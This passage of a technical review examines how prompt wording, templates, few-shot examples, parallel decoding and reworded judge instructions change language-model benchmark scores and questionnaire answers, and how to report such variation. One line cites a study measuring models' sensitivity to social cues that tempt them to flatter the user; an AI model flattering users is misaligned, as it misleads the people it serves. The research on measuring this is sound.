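Sharper probabilities might also explain why Chatterjee and colleagues often found more sensitivity in fine-tuned models when they changed something other than the template. For paraphrases of Alpaca instructions, POSIX rose from 0.25 in the base Llama-2-7B to 0.66 in the chat version. Qin and colleagues also paraphrased open-ended instructions, but they found that fine-tuning reduced IPS.

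The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. Chatterjee and colleagues trained two base models on FLAN, a collection of tasks written in many templates. For template changes on MMLU, this cut Llama-2-7B's POSIX from 1.12 to 0.23, far below the chat version's 0.81. But sensitivity to typos rose from 0.08 to 0.11, and sensitivity to paraphrases did not improve. Training on many templates seems to make a model less sensitive to template changes but not to rewording in general. Sadrieh also cites a 2024 study by Sun, Shaib and Wallace in which instruction-tuned models did worse on valid phrasings absent from their training.

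Differences in accuracy make it harder to compare model sizes by PSS or by the spread of scores. Larger models are usually more accurate, and for a given kappa, PSS is highest at 50% accuracy. A larger model can therefore look less stable than a smaller one on a hard benchmark and more stable on an easy one, even if both are equally consistent beyond chance. This may explain the rising spread in the Llama-2 chat models, because a model that does badly under every prompt has little room to vary.

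The same pattern appears when researchers compare prompts instead of models. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. The paper calls this a scaling law, but some of the relationship would appear anyway because high average scores leave less room for variation.

Other recent tests give no single answer on size:

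- In *Promptception* (2025), which tested models that read both text and images, a 1B model was highly sensitive, but models with 8 and 38 billion parameters were about equal.
- *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) also tested models that answer questions about images. Accuracy varied between prompt formats by 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.6 for the 32B version, but Gemma-3-27B varied by 5.9 points and a smaller Gemma-3 by 3.9.
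- *SyPS* (2026) measured sensitivity to social cues that might tempt a model to flatter the user. Llama-3.3-70B was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another.

These results suggest that very small models are usually the most sensitive. Beyond that, larger models are less sensitive in some families but not others. In the comparisons where model sizes are known, the largest models had about 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

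### What one solved example does

Zhuo and colleagues tested few-shot examples on four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 110 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, the same twelve templates as before, and zero, one, three, five or seven examples. Each longer prompt kept the examples from the shorter ones and added new ones.

PSS fell for every model, and the largest fall usually came from adding the first example. On ARC-Challenge, PSS fell noticeably while accuracy hardly rose, so higher accuracy can't be the main reason PSS fell there.

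Larger models gained more from additional examples. On CommonsenseQA, all four models were about equally sensitive without examples, but the larger ones became less sensitive as examples were added. This may help explain the weak effect of size in the zero-shot results. Unclear instructions about the answer format may affect all the models and hide differences that appear once examples make the format clear.

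Chatterjee and colleagues found a similar benefit from a single example on MMLU. The table shows POSIX for template changes and paraphrases.

| Model | Templates: no examples | One | Three | Paraphrases: no examples | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
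| Mistral-7B, instruct | 1.46 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first example reduced template sensitivity by more than half in three of the four models, and the next two added little. In the fourth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, one example reduced template sensitivity by only 5%, and even with three examples the model remained far more sensitive than the others.

Qin and colleagues also found that IPS fell most with the first example. They used the two templates that had produced the largest differences without examples. Their few-shot prompts also told the model to choose the best answer and reply with only its letter, which their ordinary zero-shot templates do not. If the zero-shot comparison used those templates, the instruction may have caused some of the drop. Pecher and colleagues found that clear instructions alone greatly reduced variation on multiple-choice questions.

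### Why examples help

An example can make the expected form of the answer clear. In the few-shot prompts that Qin and colleagues used, each example had the same layout as the question. After an example in which "ANSWER::" is followed by a single letter, a model will probably write a letter too, however odd the punctuation. Without the example, it might start a sentence or repeat the question.

This effect on form could account for much of the measured improvement. MATH was the only benchmark where Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to help read answers. On the others, therefore, an example that made replies easier for a program to read could lower PSS without changing the model's choices.

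POSIX can fall for a related reason. Chatterjee and colleagues had models generate five tokens for each MMLU question. If an example leads the model to write a letter followed by four predictable tokens, those tokens dilute the effect of any change in the letter's probability. This could explain why sensitivity to paraphrases fell along with sensitivity to templates, even though paraphrasing leaves the layout unchanged.

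Examples can also clarify the task, which is unclear when a prompt contains only a film review. Multiple-choice questions leave less doubt about the task, and the steady accuracy on ARC-Challenge suggests that the examples did not teach the models much science. Repeating the ProSA test with an LLM judge would show how much of the benefit remains when the format of the reply no longer affects the score.

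### The variation that examples add

Zhuo and colleagues used one set of examples in a fixed order. A different tester would probably choose other examples or order them differently, and both choices affect the results. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders on 500 questions.

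Reordering the examples changed accuracy almost as much as replacing them, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points between different orders of the same examples and 2.3 points between different sets in the same order. The choice of examples had a 46% larger effect than their order on tasks that required a written solution, and a 9% larger effect on tasks with fixed labels.

Larger models usually varied less. For Qwen2.5, the standard deviation between orders fell from 2.2 points at 0.5B to 1.2 at 7B. But in the Llama 3 series, it rose from 1.8 points at 1B to 2.8 at 8B. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

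Accuracy would vary between orders even if answers changed independently from question to question. On 500 questions, a PSS of 0.15 would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B's was about the same, so each order may have helped on some questions and hurt on others. The highest possible PSS, about 0.5, would raise this to 2.2 points. The 1.5B DeepSeek model had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so some orders must have raised or lowered its accuracy on many questions at once.

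Li and colleagues found a good order for the examples by testing up to 128 orders on a separate set of questions. But the best order for GSM8K did no better than an average one on MATH, and vice versa, so a developer would have to repeat the search for each task. Adding more examples may not solve the problem either. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) summarises earlier work in which more examples improved performance considerably but did not reduce the variance much.

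A company can fix the few-shot examples and their order in its product, so its users benefit from the model's lower sensitivity to their wording. Researchers who compare scores from different laboratories can't rely on this, because each laboratory may have used different examples.

Examples can also make some format changes more harmful. Romanou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B scored below chance when quotation marks surrounded a few-shot prompt. This may be because the examples set up a pattern for the model to continue, and the added marks interrupt it just before the answer.

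### Writing several tokens at once

The way a model writes its answer can also affect sensitivity. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a reply of only masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It can save time by filling in several tokens per step, called parallel decoding.

*Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. It used eight templates that differed by only a few words or characters, and settings under which repeated runs gave identical results.

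| Tokens filled in per step | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across templates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77.6% | 0.39 points |
| All those with confidence above 90% | 77.6% | 0.46 points |
| Two | 74.3% | 1.01 points |
| Four | 66.0% | 1.17 points |

When the model predicts several tokens in one step, it predicts each without knowing the others, so they can conflict. A small change in the prompt can also change which positions the model fills in first, which then affects the rest of the solution. Going from one token per step to four raised the variance about ninefold. Lower accuracy explains little of this increase, since it raised the possible disagreement by only about 30%.

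Qwen3-8B, which generates text from left to right, had a standard deviation of 0.30 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute its steadiness to this more restricted way of generating text. But Qwen3-8B was also right 92% of the time, and its higher accuracy is enough to explain its small advantage over LLaDA with one token per step. The clearest risk comes from forcing the model to fill in a fixed number of tokens, including low-confidence ones. Filling in only tokens above 90% confidence added little sensitivity in the test above, and it cut the number of steps by more than half in a related test on the same benchmark.

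## Open-ended answers and questions of opinion

Most of the tests so far used questions with a correct answer, but many requests have none. If a model writes an apology email to a customer, a tester can only have a judge score the email's quality. If a tester asks a model whether it agrees with a political statement, no reply is better than another, so the tester checks whether the model gives the same reply when the question is reworded.

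Researchers call both open-ended tasks and questions of opinion subjective, but rewording can change their results for different reasons. If a model is asked to write an email, its score may change because the judge scores inconsistently, even if the new email is just as good. A model's stated opinion may change because the new wording hints at a different answer.

### Scores for open-ended requests

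For the open-ended part of their 2024 study, Zhuo and colleagues tested five models, all now old, on two benchmarks. LC AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 fairly simple requests, such as making a table of the planets and their dimensions. Arena Hard Auto has 500 harder ones. Each model answered every request in three wordings: the original, a rewrite by GPT-4o and one by another GPT-4 model.

A GPT-4 judge compared each response with a stored response from a baseline model. On AlpacaEval, this gave a score between 0 and 1. A statistical correction then adjusted the score for the judge's preference for longer responses. On Arena Hard, the judge chose one of five labels, from much worse to much better than the baseline, and Zhuo and colleagues converted these to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The judge saw each pair of responses twice, once in each order, because judges can favour whichever response comes first.

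Zhuo and colleagues calculated PSS from these scores. For comparison, they calculated the average difference in quality between the responses of Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

| | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 0.036 | 0.250 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 0.022 | 0.249 |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 0.022 | 0.249 |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.258 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.013 | 0.266 |
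| Difference between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B | 0.167 | 0.275 |

On AlpacaEval, rewording a request mattered far less than replacing the larger Llama model with the smaller one, but on Arena Hard it mattered almost as much. With three wordings, a request's S is two thirds of the gap between its best and worst scores, so a PSS of 0.25 means an average gap of about 0.38, or one and a half labels. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that the models were robust to rewording on simple requests but still sensitive to it on harder ones.

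An automatic measure of similarity between the rewrites and the originals gave averages of 0.93 to 0.95, and annotators judged that 88% to 92% of a sample had the same meaning as the original. About one rewrite in ten may therefore have changed the meaning. In one published example, the rewrite asks for a "chart" of the planets instead of a table. In another, about a database query, it leaves out the name of the table to search. The baseline responses answered the original requests, so a model could lose points for following an altered one.

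### Whether harder requests cause more sensitivity

The conclusion about difficulty depends on comparing the two benchmarks, but Zhuo and colleagues warn that the PSS values are not directly comparable because the baseline responses came from different models. The scales also differ, and the comparison has other problems that they do not discuss.

They report no repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, so the Arena Hard values may contain a lot of noise from the judge. Suppose a judge labels a response slightly worse than the baseline half the time and slightly better the other half. Two scores for the same response then differ by 0.5 half the time, which gives a PSS of 0.25 without any rewording. Averaging the judgements from the two orders would lower this only to about 0.19. A real judge is surely more consistent on many requests, but with only five labels, slight uncertainty can produce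 a large difference in score.

A large source of noise may be common to all these results. Five different models all had a PSS between 0.249 and 0.266, and the difference between the two Llama models was only 0.275. If 0.275 is an average of the differences on single requests, the same noise raises it too.

Yagubyan (2026) later tested how consistent such judges are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, which makes verdicts less consistent, and shuffled their order between trials, so position accounts for some of the changes.

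Rerunning only the judge would miss some of the noise, since the model being tested may also write a different response each time. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new responses to the same prompts added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as new judgements of the same responses.

The AlpacaEval values have the opposite problem and look too low. In an earlier paper, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested 100 AlpacaEval requests in eleven wordings each, also with a GPT-4 judge. They reported an average gap of 0.163 between the better and worse of two wordings for Llama-2-70B-Chat. This gap is the same quantity as PSS, and it is at least four times any value Zhuo and colleagues found.

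Cao and colleagues used older models and perhaps more varied rewrites, but the length correction is a more likely explanation for the difference. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts and predicts what each verdict would have been if the two responses had been equally long. These predictions depend mainly on the tested model's overall performance and the difficulty of the request, and hardly at all on the quality of the particular response. If Zhuo and colleagues calculated PSS from these predictions, their low values show that the models' overall performance was steady, but we can learn little from them about single responses.

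If a model nearly always loses to the baseline, its scores also have little room to vary. Two scores can't differ by more than their sum, so PSS can't exceed twice the average score. A model that averages 2% can't have a PSS above 0.04, however erratic its responses are. This probably matters little here, because even the weaker models in the test by Cao and colleagues averaged 15% to 31%.

Harder requests may well cause more sensitivity, but this comparison does not establish that. A fairer test would sort the requests in a single benchmark by difficulty, score every answer with the same judge and scale, and repeat some prompts unchanged.

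### Which kinds of request vary most

Zhuo and colleagues also compared kinds of request within Arena Hard, which avoids the problem of different scales. They used a program to sort the 500 requests into 20 groups by meaning, then averaged the five models' PSS in each group. Requests that draw mainly on knowledge, such as business advice and IT problems, were among the steadiest, while data visualisation and scripting were among the least steady. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the less steady tasks require a lot of output and some creativity, so a model can respond in many ways.

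That is plausible, but each group has only about 25 requests, and some of 20 small groups will stand out by chance. Judge noise could also differ between groups. Two working scripts may be harder to rank than two pieces of advice, one of which contains an obvious mistake. If the judge guesses, the scripts would look more sensitive to wording.

### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao and colleagues built the RobustAlpacaEval benchmark to focus more on a model's performance with the worst wording of a request than on its average across wordings, because a user might happen to choose the worst one. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected them. The score is the estimated probability that the judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4's.

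Sadrieh cites a 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-Chat, between 54.9% with the best wordings and 9.4% with the worst. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request, so no single way of phrasing requests produced either score, and the gap depends on how many wordings they tried.

| Wordings per request | Average of the worst scores | Average of the best scores |
|---|---|---|
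| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% |

Chance alone can produce such a gap. If a model had a 30% chance of winning each comparison regardless of wording, its worst score over eleven tries would almost always be 0, and its best would be 1 on 98% of requests. The real gap is smaller, but the figures do not show how much of it comes from wording.

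Cao and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which wording of a prompt is bad. A wording's familiarity to the model did not predict its score, and neither did a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. When they asked Llama-2-70B-Chat which of two wordings would lead it to a better response, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Different models also disagreed about which wordings were bad. Cao and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank the wordings identically. It was 0.24 for all seven models and 0.44 for the three Llama models, which they describe as moderate agreement. But W averages 1/k for k models that rank at random, so three models would reach 0.33 by chance. The average rank correlation between two models is

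(k × W − 1) / (k − 1)

which is only 0.16 for the Llama models and 0.11 for all seven. Noisy scores would lower these figures too, so some wordings may be worse for most models without the test detecting it.

Combining wordings worked better than trying to choose one. Cao and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write one response by averaging its next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings. It scored 31.4%, slightly above its usual average, and no user would have received the 9.4% response. The 13B model did worse with this method, scoring 17.3% instead of its usual average of 24.0%.

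### Judges with reworded instructions

*JudgeSense* measures how much rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts on the same item. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate". The study uses 880 items and 25 judges, most of them recent.

Each judge receives both instructions twice, so the researchers can subtract the effect of chance:

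change in agreement = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

A value of −0.05 means that rewording the instruction lowers the judge's agreement by five percentage points more than chance alone does. The table shows averages over the judges whose answers were consistent enough to measure this effect.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
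| Accuracy of a statement | yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

The large loss on coherence comes mostly from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its rating. When the researchers merged the ratings into low (1 to 3) and high (4 or 5), the loss fell to 0.074. Most changed ratings had moved by only one point. The loss on coherence also differed widely between judges. It was 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.332 for Llama-3-8B. Among three Qwen3 judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable.

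The researchers left out results where a judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of repeats, because noise makes the measured loss too small. If a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one instruction and q_k under the other, the expected change in agreement is

−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

If a judge with no randomness switches from yes to no, its change is −1. If a judge with randomness answers yes 75% of the time before the rewording and 25% after, its change is only −0.25, although its usual verdict has also switched.

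*JudgeSense* treats a loss of less than 0.02 as too small to matter. Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, and after allowing for this, the loss is clearly above 0.02 only for coherence and accuracy. The test includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the forty pairs call for the same judgement.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five LLM judges five wordings of each instruction. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when they repeated an instruction and 0.40 when they reworded it. Ten people who rated responses under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

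Agreement was highest, at 0.69, when the judge had to decide whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence. It was 0.47 for correctness compared with a reference answer, and 0.28 for the general quality of a response on a ten-point scale. Fleiss' kappa counts a move from 7 to 8 as a full disagreement, which makes long scales look unstable.

Kappas were low, from 0.26 to 0.39, on yes-or-no questions about dialogue, and the length of the scale can't explain that. Some of the rewordings may have changed the standard. For example, "understandable" in one instruction became "clear and easy to comprehend" in its variant, so a clumsy but intelligible reply could reasonably get a yes under the first wording and a no under the second.

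Rankings of models sometimes changed more where individual scores varied less. When Subasic and colleagues had a judge score four models on the correctness of their answers, models changed rank in 43% of comparisons between wordings. On general dialogue quality, where individual scores varied more, the rankings changed in 0% to 10%. A likely reason is that the four models were about equally correct, so small changes in score could reorder them.

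These results are relevant to the proposal to replace rigid marking rules with a judge. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and asked only whether the response matched it, which is about the safest use of a judge. A judge that rates style or depth from 1 to 10 deserves less confidence.

### Questions of opinion

Researchers often give models political and moral questionnaires and treat the answers as the models' values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are less stable than answers to factual questions. It used three factual sets (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench, on cultural knowledge) and three opinion sets (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families had to choose one labelled option, with randomness turned off.

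For each question and each kind of change, consistency is the share of prompt variants that received the most common answer. It averaged 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on opinion questions.

| What changed | Factual | Opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Instruction, paraphrased | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
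| Spelling | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Instruction, in a logically equivalent form | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

The order of the options and the layout account for two thirds of the overall gap. The average gap across the four changes to wording and spelling is only 0.023. The paraphrases reworded the instruction, not the opinion statement, so the study provides little evidence of how rewording the statement affects answers.

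The results for option order are hard to believe. A model's most common answer must appear at least as often as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 on factual questions would mean that these models were right less than half the time when the options were reordered. But Hua and colleagues measured accuracies of 83% to 90% on ARC-Challenge for small models from the same four families.

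A possible explanation is that Kamal and colleagues compared the chosen letters rather than the options themselves. A model that chose the same option after it moved from B to D would then look inconsistent. They describe converting substituted labels back to the original letters, but they don't describe a similar step for reordered options. When the results for reordered options are excluded, the average gap between factual and opinion questions falls from 0.062 to 0.046.

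Opinion questions also tend to have graded options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Moving between these two hardly changes the answer's meaning, but the consistency measure counts it as a full change, much as a one-point change in score counts against a judge of coherence. Merging neighbouring options would show how often a model switches between agreeing and disagreeing.

Kamal and colleagues tested how strongly consistency depended on the kind of change, separately for each model and dataset. The effect was strongest on the opinion sets for Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but on ARC for Qwen. They name only the model families, so others can't easily check why Qwen differs.

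If answers to opinion questions do shift more, low confidence could be the reason. Training gives a model strong evidence about what carbohydrates are made of but mixed evidence about whether taxes are too high, so its top answer to the tax question may be only slightly more probable than the next. Kamal and colleagues did not measure probabilities, so their study does not test this explanation.

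Recent models can be fairly steady on questions that involve values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro medical cases in which different values favoured different treatments. Rewording the phrases that expressed those values changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, while rerunning the same text changed 3%. The difference was not statistically significant, though this does not rule out a small effect. Reversing the values, for example by changing which treatment the patient preferred, changed far more decisions. These cases included details about what was at stake, which a bare questionnaire item does not.

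### Rewordings that suggest an answer

Political questions are harder than factual ones to reword without changing what they imply. "Death tax" and "estate tax" can refer to the same tax, but each term is more popular with one side of the debate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) changed such contested terms while keeping the substance of the question the same. In all 20 combinations of model and answer format, answers moved towards the side that uses the term, and some models switched sides.

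A model that responds to such a term may still be interpreting the question correctly, since the term may reflect the speaker's assumptions, and people respond to such cues too. But if two researchers chose different terms and reported the answers as the model's own opinion, they would report different opinions.

Even rewordings meant to be neutral can change a study's conclusions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on the Political Compass in different languages. With the official questionnaire, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right on economic issues in one language than in another, but the difference disappeared with a paraphrased questionnaire. Paraphrasing also made another difference more common. Four of the five models were reliably further left on economics in Spanish than in English with the paraphrase,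 compared with only one with the official wording.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all such changes. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a worldview questionnaire ten times each, and each model's scores varied less between runs than the models differed from one another. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a way to measure the effects of both chance and rewording on the same question. It asks each question ten times with one wording and once with each of 30 wordings, then compares the two spreads with the differences between models. If rewording a question changes a model's answer as much as two models typically differ, a questionnaire that uses only one wording can't show which of them holds the stronger view.

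## Choosing wordings and reporting results

Which wordings to test depends on how someone will use the result. A researcher comparing models needs a score that doesn't depend on one lucky prompt. A company with a fixed instruction in its product needs to know how well that instruction works with the different ways customers phrase their requests. Someone who asks a single question needs to know whether to rely on the answer.

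### Average, best and worst scores

Suppose three models answer 100 questions in four wordings. These scores are invented.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 77 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 76 |
| B | 84 | 83 | 81 | 72 | 80 | 84 | 72 |
| C | 90 | 78 | 74 | 62 | 76 | 90 | 62 |

B has the highest average, C has the highest best score and A has the highest worst score. Each of the four wordings would give a different ranking if a tester used it alone.

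A model's average score across the listed wordings is the score to expect from a wording picked at random from that list. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this average for developers of general models. For a team building one application, they recommend comparing models by their best scores, because the team can choose the wording.

The best and worst scores become more extreme as a tester adds wordings. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses quantiles, which stabilize as the number of wordings grows. The median describes typical performance. The 95% quantile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile is what a user with no such skill might get. Four wordings are far too few to estimate the 5% or 95% quantile.

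A model with a high worst score can still give unstable answers, as can one with a steady average. Model A failed 24, 23, 22 and 23 questions under the four wordings, so it could have answered as many as 76 questions correctly under all four, or only 8 if it never failed the same question twice. A report should therefore include a measure for single questions, such as PSS, alongside the scores for each wording.

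Sadrieh measures how much of this instability the template averages hide:

hidden share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template averages) / (average gap on single questions)

For model A, the gap between template averages is 2 points. If no question failed under more than one template, the average gap on single questions would be 92 points, so averaging would hide 98% of that gap. In Sadrieh's experiments, the hidden share exceeded 70% on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. It was 15% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on nearly all the questions. Replacing a bad template would therefore fix much of the problem on HellaSwag but little of it on ANLI.

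### How much a choice of prompt can distort a ranking

*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, each with at most 0.6 billion parameters, using about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. Choosing prompts in a model's favour could move any of the six to first place, including models that came last with the default prompts.

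Wording matters less when models differ widely in ability. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 language models under three prompt variants. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between variants, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle often swapped places because their scores were close, but the strong and weak groups stayed separate. When scores are that close, reporting a group of roughly equal models is more informative than giving each an exact rank.

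Readers can't tell how many prompts a developer tried unless the developer reports it. *MEQA* (2025), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives them low marks for reporting only the best prompt's accuracy and high marks for using at least 50 varied prompts per task. Many comparisons don't need that many prompts.

### Choosing and certifying one prompt

A company that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may be choosing a prompt that was only lucky. If 20 prompts were equally good and chance moved each measured score by a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would overstate that prompt's true performance by 3.7 points on average.

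Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 handwritten prompts on three small models. For each model and benchmark, they drew five random sets each of 50, 100 and 200 questions and ranked the prompts on every set. With 200 GSM8K questions, the rankings for Phi-3-mini had an average correlation of 0.91, yet two sets had the same best prompt only 20% of the time. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, a different prompt ranked first on each of the five 200-question sets.

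To favour prompts that do well consistently, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty from each prompt's average score:

adjusted score = average − z × (standard deviation / √K)

Here K is the number of question sets and z sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1, choosing by the penalized score beat choosing by the average in six of 18 comparisons, did worse in four and tied in eight. The average gain was about 0.4 points, most of it from a single comparison. One likely reason the penalty helped so little is that a hard set of questions lowers every prompt's score. The penalty then mostly measures differences between the sets, which are little help in choosing a prompt.

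A prompt has several parts, and choosing each part separately can work better than choosing a whole prompt. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, varied five features of multiple-choice prompts: 13 instructions, 6 styles of option label, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, and either no solved examples or five. That gives

13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552

variants of each question. They ran five small models on 7,800 questions, which produced about 250 million answers and took 5,000 hours of processor time, at a cost of over $25,000 at cloud prices.

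When only a limited number of prompts could be tested, picking the best value for each feature, such as the instruction, produced better prompts than picking the best prompt tested. If a developer tests 130 random prompts, each of the 13 possible instructions appears in about ten of them, so an instruction's average score is much less noisy than the score of any one prompt. This works only if the features mostly act independently.

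DOVE's answers are public, so other researchers can study prompt sensitivity without paying for new runs. But some of its variants may exaggerate the problem. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% across variants. One arrangement put the correct option first in every question, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% without knowing any of the answers. Testers should choose the order of options without looking at the answer key.

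Once a company has chosen a prompt, it should test it on fresh questions, keeping its own instruction fixed and varying what users might write. The test should record errors of content and form separately. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which an older model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After a change of vocabulary, the model gave the same diagnosis but used the wrong field names, which could break a program that reads the reply. After a change of sentence structure, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema instead, an error that could harm a patient.

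If a prompt handles n independent requests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 requests without a failure. Thirty requests in ten wordings each would not count as 300 independent requests, because a model that handles one wording of a request is likely to handle the others.

### How many wordings and questions

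The number of wordings needed for a reliable average depends on how much the score varies between them. If the standard deviation is s and the tester wants to be within e of the average over all possible wordings with 90% probability, the number needed is about

n = (1.645 × s / e)²

In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a target of one percentage point for e. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MMLU, the standard deviation ranged from less than 0.7 points for the steadiest model to about 5.6 for the least steady. By the formula, two wordings would be enough for the steadiest model, while the least steady would need about 85.

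Their own method runs one reference model on 100 prompt variants instead of using this formula. It takes many smaller samples from the 100 and finds how large a sample must be for its average and variance to come close to those of the full set. It then uses that number of variants for every model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper estimate of the number needed for Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that testers can use a cheap model to set the number for an expensive one. Smaller models are not always more sensitive, though, so a tester should check the spread again in the final results.

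The method also underestimates how many wordings are needed when scores vary widely. It treats the 100 variants as all the possible wordings, so the error falls to zero at 100 for any model. It uses the 95th percentile of the errors, which is stricter than the stated 90% target. For a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the method would give about 55 wordings, but meeting that stricter standard requires about 120.

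More wordings don't make up for too few questions. With N questions, V wordings and K runs of each prompt, the variance of the average score is about

Q/N + W/V + I/(N × V) + R/(N × V × K)

Q is the variance between questions, and W is the variance from wording effects that are the same for all questions. I is the variance from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others, and R is the random variation between runs. Repeating prompts reduces only R, so it is usually a poor use of money when the aim is an accurate average.

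Messing tested a plan that uses a small pilot to estimate these variances and then allocates the budget where it reduces the error most. On MMLU, the plan added questions until it had used all 200 available, and then added wordings. At larger budgets, its error fell to half that of a single-prompt strategy.

A tester can also include many wordings without extra runs by dividing the questions among them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 1,000 questions, and its overall score varies between templates with a standard deviation of three points. Running every question under one random template gives the score a total standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Dividing the questions at random among 12 templates also takes 1,000 runs, but lowers the standard deviation to about 1.5 points. Every model being compared should get each question in the same wording.

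Dividing the questions gives a good average but doesn't show how each template would score on the whole benchmark. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, estimates this from a small share of the possible runs. It gives every template i an ease θ_i and every question j a difficulty β_j, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

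If a template has an ease of 1.5 and a question has a difficulty of 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 73%. The method fits these values to the completed runs and uses them to predict the rest. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the quantiles of performance over 100 templates with as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full.

Because PromptEval's model has one ease value per template, it assumes that a template that helps on one question helps on all of them. Sadrieh's results on ANLI show how wrong this assumption can be. PromptEval is therefore useful for estimating the spread of benchmark scores, but not for finding which individual answers would change.

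Results for different wordings of one question are also not independent evidence about a model's ability. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends multiplying the width of the usual confidence interval by

√(1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

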